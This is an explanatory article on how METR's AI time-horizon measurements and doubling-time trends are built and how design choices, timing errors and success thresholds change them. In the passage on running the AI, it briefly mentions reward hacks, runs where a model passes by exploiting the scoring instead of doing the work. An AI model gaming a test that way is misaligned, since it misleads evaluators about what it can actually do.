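# How Design Choices Affect Measured Trends in AI Capability

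## How a headline figure for AI progress is produced

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive models the same tests and comparing their scores with their release dates. The public usually sees a headline trend, a single number for how fast the measured capability is growing. Two such numbers dominate the current debate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, publishes the length of software task that leading AI models can handle and the time that length takes to double. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standardized tests) into one score per model. The index's headline trend is given in points per year.

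METR's plot in particular has drawn attention well outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip, and that it helped build support for slowing AI development. Transistors can be counted, but the quantity on METR's vertical axis is a statistical estimate, and METR has to make a series of decisions to produce it.

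### From tasks to a time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a fitted curve predicts it will complete with a given probability. That probability is 50% for the 50% horizon and 80% for the 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The arithmetic below uses an invented model, Model A, released in January 2025.

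METR begins by assembling a task suite, the fixed set of tasks on which it scores every model. The original suite held 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, a three-second task, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones requires a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies, which would take a professional about eight hours. METR chose these fields and chose to use self-contained tasks with clear instructions that a program can score automatically. When the program returns a grade instead of a pass or fail, METR sets the grade that counts as success, at a level meant to represent human performance. Model A's suite will have only three tasks.

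Next, METR needs a human time for each task. It pays skilled professionals ("baseliners"), with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts ("baselines"). They generally work from the same instructions as the AI and are new to the project. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which for two times is the square root of their product. Suppose three baseliners try Model A's middle task. One finishes in 40 minutes, one in 90, and the third gives up after two hours. The human time is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. An ordinary average of the two successes would have been 65 minutes, and counting the failed attempt would have raised either figure. So the length of a "one-hour task" depends on whom METR hires, how it treats failures, which average it takes and what it does when it has no valid timing. In that last case METR uses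 an expert's estimate, which Nguyen and Fithian report it did for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite. Suppose Model A's other two tasks have human times of 15 minutes and four hours.

The AI then takes the test. A language model cannot operate a computer by itself, so METR pairs it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its ongoing measurements, staff first try the model on a small development set, pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures before moving to the larger test set. Each attempt has limits on time and on how much text the model may process. The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR repeats every task, with about eight runs in the original study and six in its later practice. Reviewers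 then look for reward hacks, runs in which the model got a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. The scaffold, the limits and the reviewers' decisions all affect how many successes go into the next step. To keep the numbers round, Model A gets ten runs per task. It succeeds in eight runs at 15 minutes, five at one hour and two at four hours.

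METR now fits a success curve, which gives the model's chance of success as human time grows. Its formula is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR knows t and the successes and failures, and estimates h and β by fitting the equation separately for each model. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

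With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). Setting h at 60 minutes gives 60/75, or 80%, for the 15-minute task, 50% for the one-hour task and 60/300, or 20%, for the four-hour task. These are Model A's results, so its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. This fourfold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If β were 2 and the 50% horizon were still one hour, the model would pass about 94% of its runs on the 15-minute task and about 6% on the four-hour task.

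Real results never fit the curve exactly, so METR looks for the values of h and β that best match all the runs together. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one big family does not dominate the result. METR chose this weighting, the shape of the curve, and the success rate at which it reads off the horizon.

### From time horizons to a doubling time

Release dates enter only at this point. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the success curves make no use of them, so the exponential growth in METR's plot is an empirical result and not something the curves assume. For each frontier model, meaning one at or near the best measured performance when it came out, METR plots the 50% horizon against the date on which the developer first announced the model. The vertical axis is logarithmic: every doubling takes up the same height, and steady exponential growth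 looks like a straight line. METR then fits such a line,

log h = a + b × date

and the doubling time, the calendar time in which the fitted trend in time horizon doubles, is log 2 divided by b. The constant a fixes the level of the line, how high it stands at a given date, and b is its slope.

Suppose a predecessor of Model A came out 14 months earlier and had a 50% horizon of 15 minutes. Going from 15 minutes to 60 takes two doublings, so the doubling time is seven months.

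Kwa and colleagues did the same with 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and got 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They computed the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore covers sampling variation within METR's setup, but not the effect of using different baseliners, another kind of task or a later starting year.

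In the last step, METR decides which models count as frontier models and how far back the trend line should reach. On its measurements page, METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point in 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon. METR also chooses to fit an exponential trend, which it defends on the grounds that, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend.

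### Item response theory and the capability index

METR took the idea for its success curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics used in psychological testing. The method estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together, from the record of who got which item right. A student who solves problems that defeat most of the class receives a high ability estimate, and a problem that only the strong students solve receives a high difficulty estimate. Kwa and colleagues depart from the standard procedure by basing a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, rather than inferring it from the models' results. Nguyen and Fithian describe the Epoch Capabilities Index as a similar application of item response theory, but one in which nothing ties a model's ability to an external quantity. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks in one measure, but the unit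 has no everyday meaning, so a gain of ten index points can't be converted into hours of human work.

### What a time horizon does not measure

When an AI is said to have a two-hour horizon, the two hours refer to how long tasks take people, used as a scale of difficulty, and not to how long the AI can work unaided. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The confusion is common enough that one of the original paper's main authors listed it among the misinterpretations of the work in a METR note (2026), which describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labor.

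A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's figures, opens by loosely describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, although it then describes the method correctly.

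A 50% horizon also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave GPT-5 a particular two-hour job would therefore often face near-certain success or near-certain failure, without knowing which.

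Finally, a task counts as long only if the work cannot be divided among many people. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the previous ones.

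### Three doubling times in twenty months

METR's headline doubling time has changed over successive estimates. In March 2025 it was about seven months for models released since 2019. In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with an expanded one, TH1.1, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months. In November 2026, the month a third suite, TH2, appeared, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an updated figure of 3.6 months.

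Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. The last column of the table shows how long the 50% horizon would take to grow from one hour to 167 hours if each trend held. Kwa and colleagues count 167 hours as a month of full-time work.

| Published | Doubling time | Growth in one year | From 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 4.3 years |
| January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.6 years |
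| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 2.2 years |

Forecasters use these figures to predict future horizons. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, recalls estimating from the long-run trend that the best model would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raising the guess to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Extrapolating over the 13 months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026 gives about 40 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and about 60 hours with one of 3.6 months.

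Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The point estimates for the two models imply a doubling in roughly two months, but the 95% confidence interval for the newer one ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean hardly any growth. Cotra attributed the interval's width to saturation, which occurs when even the hardest tasks in a suite no longer separate the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, likewise described TH1.1 as nearly saturated and in need of even longer tasks. METR was therefore replacing its task suite during the same months in which the trend appeared to speed up.

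A falling series of doubling times could reflect faster progress, changes in method, or both. On the original suite alone, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from the models of 2019 to 2025 and 143 days from the models of 2024. For the period since 2023, METR's estimate was 165 days with TH1 and about a fifth lower, at 131 days, with TH1.1, which introduced new tasks and new testing software. The published series alone does not show how much of the fall from seven months to 3.6 months comes from faster progress and how much from changes in method.

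## Which errors change the growth rate and which change only the level

A change of method can raise all time horizons together and leave the doubling time as it was. It can also raise the newer models' horizons more than the older ones', and then the doubling time gets shorter. With logarithms to base 2, the trend line is

log₂ h = a + date / D

where h is the 50% horizon, D is the doubling time in months, and the date is a number of months from some fixed starting point. The constant a still sets the level, and the slope is now 1/D, the number of doublings per month.

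### Errors of a constant factor

Suppose every reported horizon is k times the true one. Multiplying h by k adds log₂ k to its logarithm, so the reported line is

log₂ h′ = log₂ k + a + date / D

An error that multiplies every measured time horizon by the same factor k moves the trend line up or down on a log scale but doesn't change the doubling time, D. If k is greater than 1, the line reaches any given horizon D × log₂ k months too early. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so it shifts a forecast by about 23 months when D is seven months and about 12 months when D is 3.6 months.

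Kwa and colleagues compare the two kinds of error using OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Getting from there to 167 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

Some large errors affect only the level. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are too high by roughly a factor of ten, but finds that this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year. The formula gives the same result for a tenfold error and a doubling time near 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues also expect models to share errors, because a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length raises every model's horizon, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon.

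In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's human timings, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, partly because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

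### Errors that grow with task length

Timing errors can change the slope if they are larger for long tasks than for short ones. A simple way to write such an error is

t′ = c · t^γ

where t is a task's true human time, t′ is the recorded one, and c and γ are constants. When γ is 1, this is a constant factor again. When γ is above 1, the recorded times are more spread out than the true ones.

A model that passes half its runs on tasks of true length h passes half its runs on tasks of recorded length c · h^γ, so the same formula converts horizons:

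log₂ h′ = log₂ c + γ · a + γ · date / D

The slope is γ/D and the measured doubling time is D/γ, so the true doubling time is the measured one multiplied by γ. The error doesn't show up in the success curves, because a curve with steepness β/γ instead of β predicts exactly the same chance of success on every task as before. Only better measurements of how long people take can reveal it.

Suppose METR records eight-hour tasks as 16 hours, times one-minute tasks correctly, and overestimates the tasks in between by a factor that grows steadily with their length. There are 8.9 true doublings between one minute and eight hours, but METR records 9.9. The ratio of recorded to true doublings, γ, is therefore 9.9/8.9, or about 1.11, so a measured doubling time of four months corresponds to a true one of about 4.4 months. If the trend instead starts with models at one hour, and METR times one-hour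 tasks correctly, three true doublings are recorded as four. The true doubling time is then about 5.3 months.

| Horizon of the earliest model | True doublings to 8 hours | Recorded doublings | True doubling time if the measured one is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 13.8 | 14.8 | 4.3 months |
| 1 minute | 8.9 | 9.9 | 4.4 months |
| 1 hour | 3 | 4 | 5.3 months |
| 2 hours | 2 | 3 | 6 months |

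A trend fitted to a few recent models is much more sensitive to errors in task length than one that goes back to 2019. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons argues that because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even timing errors that grow with length should hardly affect the doubling time. The note also reports a caveat from its author's colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic misjudgement of their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. This matters because there are only 2.9 doublings between o1, at 39 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at four hours and 49 minutes on the original suite. If the tasks near the upper end really take people half as long as METR recorded, one of those doublings is spurious.

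Kwa and colleagues found a strong case of stretched times when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting familiar with the code. Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to fixes marked as under 15 minutes, but their own baseliners took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes on four of them. For fixes marked as one to four hours, they assigned 120 minutes, close to the 132 minutes that baseliners averaged on two tasks.

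The two groups are two doublings apart by the baseliners' times and 4.9 apart by the annotators' times. That makes γ about 2.5 and turns a doubling time of 70 days into roughly 170. Six tasks are far too few to determine γ, but the models' results suggest a similar value. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew by 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and by 5.9 on SWE-bench Verified. The timing error is large enough to account for the whole difference between the two doubling times.

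It isn't clear whether γ is above or below 1 on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the recorded times for their longest tasks are too short, because they drop failed attempts and baseliners fail long tasks more often. If so, true growth is faster than measured. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, argues that random error has probably made most of the longest recorded times too long, which would mean true growth is slower than measured. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, who would finish sooner, and measured growth would again be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility.

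Even with perfect timings, measured growth rates can be distorted because difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would therefore show shorter doubling times while its horizons were in the two-to-30-minute range.

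### Errors that depend on release date

An error can also depend on a model's release date, for instance if METR switches to a more generous test setup partway through the series. Suppose the true doubling time is six months, models are released at even intervals over two years, and every model in the second year is measured at twice its true horizon. Multiplying measured horizons by k from the midpoint of a W-month window adds 1.5 × log₂ k / W doublings per month to the slope of the fitted line. Here it adds 1.5/24, so the measured doubling time falls from six months to 4.4. In a six-year window, the same jump at the midpoint would give 5.3 months.

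A new task suite need not cause such a jump if METR also scores the old models on it, as it did with TH1.1 for models going back to GPT-4. The whole series then uses the new suite, and a difference between suites changes the growth rate only if it favours stronger or weaker models.

Test software, or scaffolding, is harder to hold constant. Kwa and colleagues used one basic scaffold for most models but different ones for o1-preview and o1, which had trouble using tools. They also spent two to three engineer-weeks each on improving the performance of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. METR now chooses from scaffolds that include developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex. Matching the scaffold to the model is a fair way to measure what each model can do, but if newer models get better-fitting scaffolds, the slope measures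 progress in models and scaffolds together.

Until March 2026, METR's curve fitting contained an error that steepened the trend. The code included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and the strong models are also the recent ones. METR reports that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is small compared with the 7.5 doublings from GPT-4's four minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but it would be about a third of the measured growth between two successive models whose horizons differ by one doubling.

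### The perturbation analysis in METR's original paper

Kwa and colleagues tested how far such problems could move the forecast date at which the trend line reaches 167 hours, which they call one-month AI. For each source of error, they made 10,000 random changes to the data, refitting the line and recording the date each time.

Three of the tests resampled the tasks, the runs or the models. Another tried ten combinations of task weighting and penalty strength in the curve fit. The analysis also multiplied each task's human time by a random factor that matched the spread of real baseline times. Resampling the tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty, and random timing noise had little effect. With everything combined, the central estimate was mid-2029 and the 80% interval was about two years wide.

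The starting year mattered more than any of these. Fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, though Kwa and colleagues had less confidence in that result because it rested on seven models. The starting year had also mattered in their earlier exploratory work with tasks of a minute or longer, where the doubling time was about six months for models from 2023 onwards and about three months for models from 2024 alone. They then wrote the suite's very short tasks to extend the trend back to GPT-2.

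The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for one-month AI, while its discussion section gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The end dates differ by one year, which is half the width of the 80% interval that the analysis produced.

Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to two factors they left out: future changes in the trend and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work. Their timing test, "IID Baseline Noise", is also limited. IID stands for independent and identically distributed, meaning that each task gets its own random error, whatever its length. Such errors largely average out over 170 tasks. The test doesn't cover the possibility that METR systematically overestimates the length of long tasks, which would change the slope most.

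### Whether the choices compound

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that systematic biases and alternative methods could matter more than the noise they simulated. They examined these in an appendix, mostly one at a time. For example, they used only the best or only the worst baseline time for each task, dropped a set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, or replaced release dates with estimated training dates. They judged the results largely robust, but they ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of their data and method.

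Several individually harmless changes can add up. If three separate distortions each stretch the recorded times by a γ of 1.1, their combined γ is 1.1³, or 1.33, and a measured doubling time of four months is really 5.3 months. If some stretch the times and others compress them, they partly cancel. Testing each distortion separately shows its size and direction, but not how the distortions interact.

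METR's modelling note applies several corrections to Claude Opus 4.6, both separately and together, which gives some evidence on how the corrections interact. One keeps only private tasks, whose text METR has not published. Another adjusts for noise in the human times, and a third gives all models' success curves the same steepness.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
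| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise adjustment | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks and noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |
| Shared steepness | about 8 h 20 min |
| Shared steepness and noise adjustment | 7 h 51 min |

Multiplying the separate effects of private tasks and the noise adjustment would give an estimate of about four and a half hours. The actual estimate with both corrections is higher, but still well below the estimate with either one alone. The effects of shared steepness and the noise adjustment overlap almost completely, which suggests that they correct largely the same problem. Multiplying separate effects would therefore overstate the combined effect, while counting only the largest would often understate it.

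METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside its 95% confidence interval. For Opus 4.6 that interval starts at 5.3 hours, and using only private tasks and adjusting for noise together lower the estimate to about that point. Together they also change the slope, because the noise adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If GPT-4's horizon stays at four minutes, the endpoints from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 imply a doubling time of 4.6 months with the standard figure and 5.5 months with the corrected one. A line fitted to all the models in between would change less. The noise adjustment is also very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for frontier models.

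## The success threshold: 50, 80 or 99 percent

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the noise adjustment cuts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% but raises its 80% horizon by 9%, to one hour and 16 minutes. METR's choice of which success rates to report changes the level of the trend far more than its slope.

### The horizon at any success rate

The success curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) makes the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal to (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives the p-horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with probability p:

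t_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so t_p equals h. At 80%, it equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). At 99%, the divisor is 99^(1/β). METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve that gives h and doesn't run a separate test for it.

If the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, then 4^(1/β) = 5, so β is log 4/log 5, or about 0.86. GPT-5 comes close to this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 5.5, which gives a β of about 0.81.

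### Why the 50% and 80% trends agree

Taking logarithms of the p-horizon gives

log t_p = log h + (1/β) log(1/p − 1)

If every model has the same β, the last term is the same for all of them. Changing the threshold then multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time does not change.

METR's standard method allows each model its own β, so the 50% and 80% trends could in principle differ. An early version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gave doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. This match is weak evidence that the trends are the same, because the two figures could hardly have come out far apart. The 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. If the gap had narrowed steadily from sixfold to fourfold over the six years of data, the 80% horizon would have gained 0.6 doublings on top of the ten or so that both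 horizons made, and its doubling time would have been about 200 days. That is well within the margin of error on the 50% figure, which was about 40 days either way.

Other evidence also suggests that the separate values of β are mostly noise. METR refitted its curves with one family of tasks left out at a time and predicted the results on the missing family. Of all the curves it tried, the logistic curve with a single β for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared β beat separate ones on 11. With a shared β, the 80% trend adds no information about growth to the 50% trend.

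Over a short window, the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates because each model's curve has its own slope, β. A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post about large language models (LLMs), calculated that Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.6 times its 80% horizon on the original suite. That puts the 80% horizon at about 27 minutes. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon therefore more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. The way the curve is fitted may explain part of this difference. METR points out in its note on limitations that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon.

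On its measurements page, METR reasons that because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, the true horizon at higher success rates should follow a similar trend. The formula implies this if β is stable. But the 80% figures are weak evidence for it, because they come from the same curves as the 50% figures, and those curves may not accurately predict the rare failures that determine a 99% horizon.

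### Ord's constant-hazard model

A different curve gives quite different answers at high success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. In the model that Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted to METR's results, an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

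p = (1/2)^(t/h), so t_p = h · ln p / ln(1/2)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model has one parameter per agent, while METR's has two, so it fixes the ratio between an agent's horizons at any two success rates. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is always 0.32h and the 99% horizon is about h/69. METR's logistic curve, with β at 0.86, puts the 99% horizon at about h/207. The table applies both models to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

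| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 14 seconds |

Ord judged by eye that the exponential curve fits about as well as the logistic one overall, better for some agents and worse for others, and called for a formal comparison. The exponential curve assumes a constant hazard, which requires the 50% horizon to be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times the 80% horizon, which is some evidence against the exponential curve. This evidence is not decisive, because the penalty that METR removed from its curve fitting in March 2026 had exaggerated the gap, and noise in the human times also widens it by flattening the curves.

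Ord also offers a way to reconcile the two. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, each can have a constant hazard while their average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential. METR's human results also show a slower decline. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. This could be because people recover from mistakes better than AI agents do, or because the human curve mixes people of different ability.

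The constant-hazard model also implies that the horizons at all success thresholds have the same doubling time, because halving the hazard doubles every horizon. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord expects the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the delay would be about 22 months under a constant hazard and 28 months under the logistic curve.

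### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

Many practical uses need a success rate above 80%. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, real-world tasks often require 95% or higher. METR says that when reliability is critical and results are hard to check, work is worth automating only above 98%.

METR nevertheless considers it impossible to fit a 99% horizon with its present data. In its note, it estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A simple probability calculation gives a similar number. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so a perfect score on fewer tasks could not rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths, from seconds to more than 20 hours.

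Running the same tasks more often would not fill the gap. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while METR's curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. A second success on the same task therefore adds little information about how the model would do on a different task.

Faulty tasks are the other obstacle. If 2% of tasks are broken or wrongly scored, even a perfect model gets 98%, and its 99% horizon is zero, so METR wants label errors far below 1%. The tasks would also have to be very short. At h/207, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of 35 seconds. METR explains on its measurements page that such short tasks are harder to design and harder to time reliably.

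### Typical and marginal success

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean that a model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty for that length (typical success), or that its chance of success averages 80% over all one-hour tasks, easy and hard (marginal success).

An invented Model B has a h/(h + t) chance of success on a task of average difficulty, where t is the task's length and h is 60 minutes. At each length, a third of tasks are average, a third are as hard as average tasks 20 times as long, and a third are as easy as average tasks one-twentieth as long. On 15-minute tasks, Model B succeeds 80% of the time on average ones, 99% on easy ones and 17% on hard ones. Its typical success is 80%, but its marginal success is only 65%, because its success rate is 63 points lower on hard tasks than on average ones and can be at most 20 points higher on easy ones.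 Its marginal success reaches 80% when tasks are about three and a half minutes long. At 60 minutes, the gains and losses cancel exactly, and both definitions give 50%.

These terms come from Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss estimated the success curves and the trend line together, rather than in sequence, using item response theory. His version was Bayesian, so it combined prior assumptions with the data to give a probability distribution for each unknown. Each task has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and individual tasks deviate randomly from that average. An AI's ability depends on its release date, plus a random deviation. Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability, which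 fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

With exponential growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months, close to METR's. But difficulty varied greatly among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor was about 22. Moss found that marginal 80% horizons were about a tenth as long as typical ones, and the gap was wider for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes and a typical horizon of 21 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR was reporting something like typical success, while users need the marginal figure because they do not know in advance how hard a task will be for an AI.

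METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the method is closer to marginal. The data METR fits near one hour include every run on every task of that length, so the curve already averages over easy and hard tasks. METR never estimates an average difficulty for each length, so it could not compute typical success. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figures are typical, but doubted that they are properly marginal without an explicit average over difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition supports Kwa. It defines the horizon through the average success rate on tasks of a given length, which is the marginal sense. METR's regression estimates that average directly if the curve has the right shape.

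In the same discussion, a statistician who does some work with METR described a similar Bayesian model. It also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were far shorter than METR's. The statistician thought the difference probably came from tasks that no baseliner had timed. Moss had pooled these with the timed tasks, while the statistician used only timed tasks for the horizons. If an expert estimates 30 minutes for a job that takes three hours, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard 30-minute task. Such errors widen the apparent spread in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon. Moss thought this could explain the difference and said the 80% results depended largely on prior assumptions.

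The tenfold overstatement is therefore doubtful, and METR's 80% horizons may be too short. In a modelling note, METR estimates that correcting for noise in task lengths should raise them by perhaps 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Replacing the logistic curve with a reasonable alternative can make the horizons of recent models up to twice as long.

### Thresholds relative to human performance

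Forecasters often treat a long enough time horizon as a sign of human-level AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that people also fail more often as tasks get longer. The curve fitted to the results of METR's human baseliners gives 50% success at 98 minutes, 22% at 16 hours and about 3% for month-long tasks. If that trend holds, an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a 50% time horizon of less than a month.

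The post's alternative is the length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. With h and β for the AI and h′ and β′ for people, the crossing point t* is

log t* = (β log h − β′ log h′) / (β − β′)

GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, nearly twice its 50% horizon. From the earliest models to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. If both exponential trends continued, the human-relative horizon would reach a month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

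The measure is unstable because its denominator, β − β′, approaches zero as an AI's curve becomes almost as flat as the human one. The crossing point then grows without limit. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose β had nearly fallen to the human value, the formula gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number literally, since both success rates are close to zero for such long tasks. The measure's faster growth rate also calls for caution, because much of the growth comes from small changes in β, which METR's data determine poorly. A flatter curve can also result from more failures on short tasks. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, so part of its human-relative horizon may reflect this weakness.

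METR has played down its human success rates because the baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and METR's note on limitations adds that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. The post tests this objection by assuming that properly motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon then falls to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The forecast is less sensitive to this assumption. The post uses a hyperbolic trend, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and has AI overtaking people at all task lengths in September 2026 with METR's baselines, in December 2026 if people complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, and in April 2027 if they complete 80%. But all three dates assume this trend, and the post acknowledges that the statistical support for it depends heavily on which models are included.

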